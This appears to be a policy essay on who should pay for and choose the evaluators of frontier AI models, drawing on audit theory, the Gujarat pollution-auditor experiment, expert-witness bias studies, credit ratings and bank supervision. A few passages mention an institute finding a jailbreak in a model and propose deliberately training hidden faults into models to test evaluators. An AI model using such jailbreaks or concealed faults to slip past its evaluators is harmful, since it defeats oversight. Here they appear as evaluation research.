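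Knowledge about safety is what economists call a public good. The National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003) describes the two properties that make knowledge a public good: using an idea again neither depletes it nor adds to its cost, and keeping it to oneself is difficult and usually expensive. Any number of people could use a reliable test for deception, which would benefit the public as well as developers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore recommends that governments fund tests of frontier AI as they fund other scientific measurement, with legal protection from the developers being tested.

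Suppose the test suite is also worth 30 to the general public. Developers then receive 20 of the total benefit of 50, or 40 percent. If everyone paid in proportion to benefit, developers would pay 4 of the 10 that the suite costs and taxpayers would pay 6. Nobody knows the real proportions, but developers are unlikely to receive the whole benefit.

Someone who agrees with Pigou would reply that potential victims should not have to pay for protection from harm, even though they benefit from it. It would be odd, for example, to bill the neighbours of a chemical plant for the safety inspections that protect them. This argument seems right for a test of one developer's product, but it is much less convincing for basic research into testing or for work on risks that the payers did not create.

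Foreign and open-weight models are the clearest example of the latter. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, and a public body may need to test models whose developers are hard to charge because they have no office or sales in the country. Under a levy, American companies would pay for tests of their foreign competitors' models, although they did not create those risks and gain no more than other Americans from the results. Taxes are a fairer way to fund this work.

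Developers may also pass a levy on to their customers. Supporters of general taxation might object that the levy would then act as a sales tax on AI, which customers pay regardless of income. For Pigou, however, raising the price is part of the levy's purpose, because people who use a risky product should face its full cost. How much prices rise depends partly on competition. A developer whose exempt or foreign rivals sell a close substitute can't raise its price by much, so it may have to accept lower profits or cut research.

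Whether customers or research give up resources matters for safety spending in general. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. In its analysis, slowing capability research delays the benefits that customers would get once that research is finished. If finishing it would quickly free computing power to serve customers, they should give up some now. Otherwise the delay does little harm, and capability research should contribute too. A legislature that charges developers doesn't control whether the money comes from customers or from capability research.

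Charging for each test can also discourage testing. Economists usually like user fees because, as Lietzan explains, a price equal to the cost of a service stops people from using too much of it. But developers already want too few voluntary safety tests, and a fee would make them want fewer. Congress bars the Coast Guard from charging for search and rescue, where a fee could discourage people from calling for help. A testing fee could similarly discourage a developer from letting an institute see its next model. If the test is compulsory, a fee does little to discourage testing, but it also loses most of its efficiency advantage, because developers will take the test at almost any price. Lietzan concludes that the efficiency argument doesn't work for periodic fees that pay for regulation in general.

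The better reason to prefer a levy is that one written into law could bring in money every year, while Congress may not provide even the $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI. Saving taxpayers money is a poor reason, since that sum would cost each American about 30 cents a year. Lietzan notes that some people see the annual fight for appropriations as a useful check on agencies that would otherwise grow too easily. That concern is fair for a large bureaucracy but less pressing for an institute as small as CAISI.

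### How a client gains influence over its auditor

The strongest case against having the client pay comes from the theory of financial auditing. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality by the probability that an auditor discovers a fault and the probability that it then reports the fault. Even an expert auditor can fail to report a fault it has found if it wants to keep the client.

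Simunic and Stein (1986) explain DeAngelo's reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor learns how a client works during the first audit, so later audits are cheaper. Suppose the first audit costs the auditor 100 and each repeat costs 70, and the client will pay 90 for a repeat because changing auditors is a nuisance. Two repeat audits then bring in 40 more than they cost. Auditors compete for this future profit by bidding low for the first audit, so its fee falls to about 60. The winner starts with a loss of 40 and recovers it only if the client stays, so the client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

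Other clients give the auditor a reason to resist. If the public discovers that an auditor hid a fault to please one client, the auditor may lose all its clients. DeAngelo treats this possible loss as a sort of bond that the auditor forfeits for cheating, which implies that larger audit firms are more independent. With 20 clients like the one above, an auditor that refuses to hide a fault loses 40, while one that hides it risks 800. Refusing is the better choice financially if the chance of discovery is above 5 percent. With six clients, the chance has to be above 17 percent, and with only one, the auditor always does better by hiding the fault. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats a spread of fee income across clients as the main private safeguard.

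These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that a specialist AI auditor has so few possible clients. The chance of discovery may also be low, since developers control most of the evidence. Accenture has many other clients it could lose in a scandal, but offending Anthropic would also put its other business with that company at risk.

Simunic and Stein questioned the theory because nobody had shown that auditors learn as much from a first audit as the theory assumes, and because they found several of its links vague. Another weakness is that the bond works only if clients leave an auditor that loses its reputation. Companies that want to convince investors probably would, but a developer that only has to show that it hired an auditor might prefer one known to be lenient.

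Published results can mislead even if every evaluator is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled companies that obtain several credit ratings and publish only the best. If two evaluators are each equally likely to score an AI model 10 points too high or 10 points too low, a single score is right on average. But if the developer sees both scores and publishes the higher, the published score is on average 5 points too high, and with three evaluators it is 7.5 points too high. If the evaluators' errors were only 1 point, the bias would be a tenth as large. Developers therefore gain most from shopping for a rating when readers don't allow for the missing results and the product, like an AI model, is very hard to assess.

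Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro added dishonest raters in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, agencies exaggerate quality to win business, issuers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. More competition between agencies can make this worse by giving issuers more opportunities to shop for ratings. Exaggeration is also more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures that would expose the agency are rarer. The model fits the history that Kalkar and colleagues recount, in which a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency before the 2008 financial crisis would take its securities to another.

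Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found that the problem would shrink considerably if issuers had to pay before they learned the rating and every rating had to be published. A government could impose both rules on AI audits without a levy. OpenAI used to require its written approval for publication, which would have broken the second rule. The rules would do less about an auditor's interest in being hired again, which can be removed only if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

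### Influence over the total budget

A levy can take the choice of auditor away from developers. If a public body collects the money and assigns the auditors, no developer can dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. However, developers as a group may still influence how much money is available for audits.

In the earlier example, the test suite was worth 20 to the developers and 30 to everyone else. If it cost 25 instead of 10, society would still gain from building it, but the developers would lose by paying for it and would have good reason to lobby against it. An industry that pays for testing will tend to support tests that reassure its customers and resist those that mainly protect outsiders. A few large companies can also organise more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little.

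Developers get a chance to influence the tester whenever a levy comes up for renewal. The US Food and Drug Administration agrees performance goals with the drug industry as part of its fee programme, and Lietzan reports that the consumer group Public Citizen has complained of being left out of those discussions. The way a fee is calculated can also create a conflict of interest. A tester that receives a percentage of AI revenue loses income when it delays a profitable model, even if nobody at the company puts pressure on it. The legislature could avoid this by fixing a total sum for several years and dividing it among developers.

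Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping developers and evaluators out of the fund's management and having a publicly accountable body approve its budget and fees. They would also forbid extra pay for evaluators that find more failures, since that would bias results toward finding failures. These rules seem sensible, but they don't stop developers from lobbying the legislature that wrote them.

In Figueroa and colleagues' model, limiting the regulator's budget can improve outcomes, because the regulator cares about consumers but ignores firms' profits and so investigates small harms too much. Some resistance from industry could then be useful. But when expected harms are large, they conclude that the regulator needs enough resources to investigate. Frontier testing is mainly about severe risks, so a budget that is too small looks more dangerous than one that is too large.

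### Whether small developers should pay

A size threshold avoids the cost of collecting small sums. If checking a company's accounts and billing it costs $10,000, a levy that raises $2,000 from that company loses money. A threshold also takes account of ability to pay, since a fixed charge that a large developer would hardly notice could use up the money a start-up had set aside to hire a researcher. Established companies might welcome such a charge because it would keep out competitors.

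Governments can limit this barrier without a complete exemption. Lietzan describes how the US patent office charges less to apply for a patent than to keep it in force, so inventors can try an idea before they pay most of the fees. A levy could similarly start low and rise with revenue. This would also reduce the sudden increase in charges at a threshold, which gives a company just below it a reason to stay there or to split in two.

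The main objection to a threshold is that a small company might build a dangerous model, and Shavell's formula suggests that it would be less careful than a large one. If a firm with $50 million in assets could cause $10 billion of harm, it can lose at most 0.5% of that amount. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell lists inability to pay for harm as one factor favouring regulation over lawsuits.

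This is a strong argument for testing small firms' models, but a weak one for charging those firms the levy. A levy doesn't make a small firm more careful, and it leaves the firm with even less money to compensate victims. So it makes sense to set a higher threshold for paying than for testing. Large developers may resent subsidising tests of their smaller rivals' models, but taxpayers could cover the cost of those tests, for the same reason they might cover tests of foreign models.

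Lietzan warns that full dependence on fees can discourage an agency's staff from administering waivers that would benefit society. A safety tester funded entirely by fees may likewise be reluctant to grant exemptions, so the legislature, rather than the tester, should probably set the threshold for them.

Barriers to entry could make AI more or less safe. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm competing to win a whole market investigates harm less than a monopolist would, because investigation puts it at a disadvantage. But several firms investigating a little can together learn more than one firm investigating a lot, especially if luck largely decides who wins. A levy that drove out small developers could therefore increase or reduce safety research.

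### What theory leaves to be measured

Theory predicts that an auditor will be more lenient if the client chooses and pays it, but not how much more lenient. In DeAngelo's account, that depends on how likely the public is to discover a hidden fault and how much the auditor would then lose. Nobody has good figures for either in AI. The effect of developers shopping for a favorable evaluator depends on how much honest evaluators disagree. Researchers could measure this disagreement fairly cheaply by giving several teams the same model and access, and comparing their reports before the developer sees any of them.

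Changing who pays the auditor could have quite different effects from changing who picks the auditor, and most proposals change both at once. Separating these effects would require cases in which the company still pays but someone else assigns the auditor, and cases in which only the source of the money changes. The industry's influence over budgets is harder to measure, because it would show up as tests that nobody ran. The best available evidence on these questions comes from older industries, where researchers have compared inspectors' reports with independent checks.

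## Randomised experiments on who pays the inspector

Economists expect auditors to go easy on clients who choose and pay them. To measure this leniency, researchers can randomly select which companies choose their own auditors, then compare the auditors' reports with the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

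### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

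Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, auditors must often have skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and let the other 240 keep hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors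 whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point.

| Share of readings | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
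|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, by the colleges' checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the legal limit, by the auditors' reports | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap between the two | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulates just below the limit, by the colleges' checks | 19% | 14% |
| Particulates just below the limit, by the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut this share by about 80 percent. The last two rows suggest that auditors tended to cheat by writing down a figure between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which made the plant appear compliant but not suspiciously clean. Some evidently still did so under the new rules.

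Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. The terms of the job in Gujarat made a large difference to what the same firm reported, whereas critics of AI evaluators tend to ask about an evaluator's friends and donors.

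About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the effect sound broader than it was. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

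Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where they were likely to lead to these penalties.

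### Which change made the difference

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the central pool. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. For example, a plant that still picks its auditor can pick a lenient one even if a pool pays, and a plant can secretly pay an auditor assigned by the regulator if the regulator never checks the readings.

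Higher fees alone probably would not have made audits much more accurate. Auditors under the new rules earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but the researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. An auditor who cared only about money and feared no checks would have accepted the higher fee and kept making up numbers.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. During 2009, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules drifted down, as it would if those plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of 2010, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonus therefore probably made auditors more accurate, but this evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the bonus started everywhere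 at once and the researchers also reallocated auditors at the start of the year. Auditors had already reported more pollution under the new rules in 2009, so the other changes had a considerable effect without the bonus.

Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat checks improved accuracy by themselves. Late in the second year, audit firms with a recently checked client plant reported more accurately at plants that hired their own auditors, though not at plants under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues think these firms realised that the colleges might check plants outside the new rules too. If so, a government could improve AI audits somewhat without changing who pays for them, by funding a small body to recheck the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

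The experiment could not show whether industry or taxpayers should fill the pool, because the researchers filled it with money they had raised for the study. Gujarat later chose industry. In 2015 the state began using software to assign auditors at random, and according to J-PAL the plants pay a fixed cost for the audit, so they can neither pick their auditor nor bargain over the fee. J-PAL doesn't report how accurate the auditors have been since. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

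India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also raise the possibility of random allocation. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes this as a response to the Gujarat evidence, but calls for pooled payment as well. Nearly a fifth of posts at the central pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025, it notes, and a better audit market is of limited use without enough staff to read the reports.

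### Experts who know which side hired them

The Gujarat auditors made up numbers, which most AI evaluators presumably don't do. A more realistic worry is that honest evaluators will favour their client when the evidence is unclear, as experiments suggest many other professionals do.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders' risk from the same case files. They led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time.

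Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts earned only $400 and that each got a 15-minute pep talk from a retired lawyer posing as counsel for one side or the other. That was enough for the prosecution's experts to score offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's did on a checklist for psychopathy. In 29 percent of pairings, the prosecution's expert was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary variation would produce less than 3 percent of the time. The gap could be wider in real trials, where experts are not randomly assigned and lawyers can choose those who already lean their way.

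Accountants showed a smaller bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those assigned to the investor, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. A real client might have had more influence, since the cases were hypothetical, no client was paying the auditors, and the auditors had unusually good reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form mentioned auditor bias.

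In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues varied how advisers were paid. They had 56 members of the public advise either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, for a flat fee, a share of the gains, or the chance of more business from the client. Each adviser then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and earned extra if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Despite this incentive, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The form of payment made no significant difference. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's valuation.

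This is a problem for rules that only regulate the fee. OpenAI, for example, promises that no payment to its outside assessors depends on their results, but a flat fee did not stop the advisers from siding with their clients. The comparison is limited, though, because the advisers' job was to help one side, whereas an AI evaluator's job is to be neutral. The experiment also split only 56 advisers between three kinds of payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

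A third experiment found that a few minutes of getting to know the client didn't significantly increase the bias. This is only slightly reassuring about embedded evaluators, who may share an office with developers' staff for months.

More recent research on expert witnesses has had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's side. A structured method for weighing rival explanations didn't reduce this bias. An evaluator could similarly give an AI model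 a fair overall rating while emphasising evidence that suits the developer, and most readers of a summary would not notice.

Another experiment comes closer to the question of who should pick the auditor. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports on 81 Chinese auditors who answered a questionnaire about an imagined audit, which varied how the auditor got the job. Their answers showed more independence when a regulator had designated the auditor. Because the audit was imagined, this is much weaker evidence than Gujarat's repeated readings, but the results agree.

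### From smokestacks to AI models

The Gujarat reform relied on checks that are hard to copy in AI. The law set a limit for each pollutant, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, and the colleges that did the checks used the same methods as the auditors. Few tests of AI models have an agreed pass mark. The developer may also change the model before a second team tests it. If the second team finds a jailbreak that the first missed, the first may have been unlucky or less skilled rather than lenient.

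Some AI findings are easy to check. Once the UK institute had found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, another team with the same version of the model could have tried it. Repeat checks would therefore be good at exposing an evaluator that invented a fault or misreported a score on a fixed test. They would be much less likely to expose one that didn't search very hard for faults, which is the kind of leniency a developer would be most likely to want.

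Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a public body could train a hidden fault into a model and give that model to several evaluators. This would measure their skill and effort, but it would check for leniency only if the evaluators couldn't tell the test from an ordinary job.

Random assignment also works less well with so few companies. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only six developers signed the White House accord, and few evaluators are qualified to examine them. An evaluator that displeased a developer could expect to work with it again soon, whoever made the assignments. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, which seems more sensible than a lottery when one team knows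 biology and another knows cybersecurity. Duflo and colleagues write that assignments might have to last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. With so few developers, however, a public body could recheck all six audits instead of a random fifth.

Even accurate reports might change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed that of industrial plants in Gujarat. The plants that cleaned up faced a regulator that could have their electricity cut off, whereas CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. A pooled fund could make evaluators more honest without making any developer fix the problems evaluators find.

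On the other hand, client bias may be a bigger problem in AI than in fields where measurement is better. In the forensic experiment, the bias was stronger on the less standardised of the two scoring tools, and Otzipka and Volbert cite research that found it particularly in ambiguous cases. Much of AI evaluation is ambiguous and unstandardised. This is a good reason to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, even if nobody can check the results as easily as a chimney reading.

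All of these experiments involved other professions, but researchers could run a similar one on AI evaluators fairly cheaply. They could give every evaluator the same test results from one model, tell half that the developer was their client and the other half that a public body was, and compare the two groups' conclusions. Detecting an effect as large as the biggest in the forensic study would take about 45 evaluators. Detecting one as small as the effect among accountants would take about 230, which could be most of the people who evaluate AI safety full time.

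## Statistical comparisons of inspectors and regulators under different payers

The researchers in Gujarat assigned inspectors at random, but governments rarely do, so most evidence on who should pay comes from changes that happened for other reasons. Researchers can compare an inspector's verdicts before and after a new party starts paying, or two overseers who examine the same firms but are funded by different sources.

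Researchers who compare auditors under different payers have to rule out other explanations. If an auditor passes more firms after the firms begin to pay it, the firms may have improved that year. Careful researchers therefore also track a second auditor whose funding didn't change. If the first auditor's pass rate rises by 12 points and the second's by 4, general improvement probably explains 4 points. The other 8 may come from the change of payer or from anything else that happened only to the first auditor.

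Statistical comparisons are usually weaker evidence than a good experiment, but some of them cover public bodies that depend on fees, whereas the auditors in Gujarat were private firms. A levy would make an evaluation institute such as CAISI a fee-funded public body.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. American agencies used to earn their money by selling subscriptions to their publications to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors read ratings that somebody else had bought. It would be just as hard to charge users of AI models for test results that anyone can copy.

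For four years, Moody's and S&P rated many of the same bonds while only Moody's charged the issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used Moody's ratings as the benchmark for S&P's on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bond. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

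The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Using Moody's as a benchmark makes this study fairly convincing, because a change in the economy should have affected Moody's ratings too. S&P also raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. Another possible explanation is that companies that pay an agency also show it private information, which could matter most for financially weak companies. But this doesn't explain the link with fees very well.

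S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, so its higher ratings afterward were not necessarily less accurate. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), Samuel Bonsall studied both agencies' switches and found signs that ratings became more informative once issuers paid. An agency could become more lenient and better informed at the same time, and so could an AI evaluator whose client gives it better access.

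The switch also made issuers both the ones paying for ratings and the customers who could take their business elsewhere. The study can't establish which of these two changes raised the ratings.

Issuers also paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Issuer payment can't be the whole explanation, because Moody's had by then charged issuers for more than 30 years. Moody's employees testified that the company's culture changed after it went public, and that managers then told staff to focus on revenue and market share.

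The value of the client also seems to have mattered. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers. Securities from large issuers lost more of their value, especially if they were issued in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Both kinds of issuer paid for their ratings, but a large issuer could bring an agency much more business. Every frontier developer is a large client in this sense.

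Some people in finance doubt that a different payer would help much. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* recounts the argument that rating agencies depend so much on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth the risk of losing it, but also cites several papers that found higher ratings where issuers pay. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business. He argues that critics are wrong to expect that ending this incentive alone would make ratings accurate, and suggests that revenue from investors might do more. Similarly, an AI evaluator that no longer needed to please developers would still need a reason to work hard.

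### Bank supervisors who charge fees

Bank supervision is a closer match for a levy, because the supervisors are public bodies and no bank can refuse an examination. But American banks can choose who examines them, because they can get their charter, or licence, from either the federal government or a state. Blair and Kushmeider (2006), in *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*, explain that this choice determines who supervises a bank and what it pays for supervision.

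| Supervisor | Banks it examines | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| State banking departments | Banks with a state charter | Mostly fees from those banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System | Deposit insurance funds |
| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks that are members of its system | Interest on government securities |
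| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Banks with a national charter | Fees from those banks, about 99 percent in 2004 |

State-chartered banks pay their state for supervision, but the FDIC and the Federal Reserve examine them free of charge. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Because the rules set the schedule in advance, a bank can't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come in a bad year.

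Examiners rate a bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and 69 percent of the downgrades to a 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so on average a bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap between federal and state ratings was largest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

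What happened to the banks later suggests that the states were too lenient rather than the federal examiners too harsh. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed. Individual banks with a gap one standard deviation larger were also 40 percent more likely to become "problem banks" later. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these patterns don't prove cause and effect. The second pattern is also partly circular, because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5.

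Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations, but their lending grew just as fast. Strict oversight therefore did little visible harm to borrowers, at least in the short run.

The rotation is convincing evidence that state and federal supervisors behave differently, but much weaker evidence of why, because they differ in many ways besides their funding. State supervisors seem to have worried about local jobs. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent larger. States that spent more on training examiners and states with more experienced staff were tougher.

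Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation. States whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were, if anything, tougher, perhaps because better examiners get more job offers. This is somewhat reassuring for AI evaluators whose staff come from developers or leave to join them, but it is not conclusive, because Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said in an earlier draft that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states.

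The evidence on fees is indirect because the researchers had no data on what each bank paid its state. They did know that fees rise with a bank's assets, so if fees make supervisors lenient, supervisors should be most lenient with large banks. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 30 percent larger for a bank one standard deviation bigger. But a big bank also employs more people, is harder to understand, and can switch to another supervisor more easily, and any of these could explain the result.

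To isolate the effect of fees, researchers would have to compare banks of similar size and risk that pay different amounts. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines how a bank regulator's funding shapes its incentives.

The FDIC's record suggests that industry money alone isn't enough to make an overseer lenient. Banks' insurance premiums help fund the agency, yet it made 60 percent of the downgrades at the banks it shared with state examiners. Unlike a state department, however, the FDIC loses money when a bank fails, and banks can't buy federal deposit insurance from anyone else. The Federal Reserve, which charges no premiums, made 73 percent of the downgrades at the banks it shared with state examiners. Industry money may therefore have some effect, but the Federal Reserve's banks were also larger, and the two agencies differ in other ways.

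Agarwal and colleagues also compared supervisors across all American banks and thrifts (savings institutions that mainly make home loans), which added two federal supervisors that charged fees, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). When the researchers compared each bank only with itself and allowed for changes over time, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were still tougher than the states, while the OCC and the OTS were not clearly different from the states. This is what one would expect if fees encourage leniency, but the researchers draw no conclusion from it because banks chose when to move to or from the OCC and the OTS, perhaps for reasons that also affected their ratings.

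### Banks that change supervisors

A supervisor funded by fees loses income when a bank leaves. Under the OCC's 2004 fee schedule, a bank with $100 billion in assets paid about $8.5 million a year, while a bank with $700 million paid about $160,000. Losing the larger bank would cost the OCC as much as losing more than 50 of the smaller ones.

Blair and Kushmeider report that the OCC cut its fees, especially for the largest banks, after 28 national banks switched to state charters in 1994 and another 15 did so in 1995. They found that competition for banks had made supervisors reluctant to raise fees, and warned that this could leave supervisors without enough money to do their job properly.

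Supervisors can also compete by offering lighter rules. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, points out that in the early 2000s the OCC let national banks avoid state laws against predatory lending, which gave banks a reason to switch to a national charter. It quotes a 2017 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, warned that regulators may feel pressure to favour firms when those firms can choose their regulator.

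Agarwal and colleagues recount that Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched regulators in 2007. It moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) after the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had increased its scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had criticised a risky type of mortgage. The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. If six developers funded an AI evaluation institute equally, each would supply slightly more, about 17 percent.

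A 2010 law abolished the OTS the following year and moved its thrifts to other supervisors, mainly the OCC and the FDIC. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) found that supervision became stricter and that these thrifts then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent. The OCC charged fees, as the OTS had, so many thrifts came under stricter supervision without a switch to tax funding. The stricter supervision could be due to the new supervisors' different habits or to thrifts having one fewer supervisor to choose from, and the comparison can't separate the two.

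### Factory audits and car inspections

Large retailers and clothing brands rely on private auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour or lock fire exits, because a scandal at a supplier can hurt them too. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. This is direct evidence of how audit results differ with the payer, and it comes from far more audits than the Gujarat experiment did.

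This evidence is still weaker than Gujarat's, because nobody rechecked the auditors' findings. Factories that pay for their own audits may have fewer violations, or may have more say in arranging the audits. Short and colleagues also found fewer reported violations when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the audit team had less training or experience. A government that changed only who pays AI evaluators would not address these other causes. The finding about repeat visits also suggests that an evaluator who spends months inside one company should eventually be replaced.

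Car inspections come closer to isolating the effect of letting customers choose their inspector. In many American states, drivers must have their cars' emissions tested, and they choose and pay a private garage to do it. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

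The driver paid in every case, so who paid can't explain why some garages were more lenient than others. The difference apparently came from how many other garages drivers could choose from. Areas with many garages may also have newer or better-kept cars, but that wouldn't explain why garages there lost more of the customers they failed.

The result fits Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model of rating agencies, in which competition can make it easier for issuers to shop for favorable ratings. A larger market may therefore not make AI auditors more independent. The White House accord could make auditors more lenient if many new firms compete for the six companies' business.

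### Industry money or the choice of overseer

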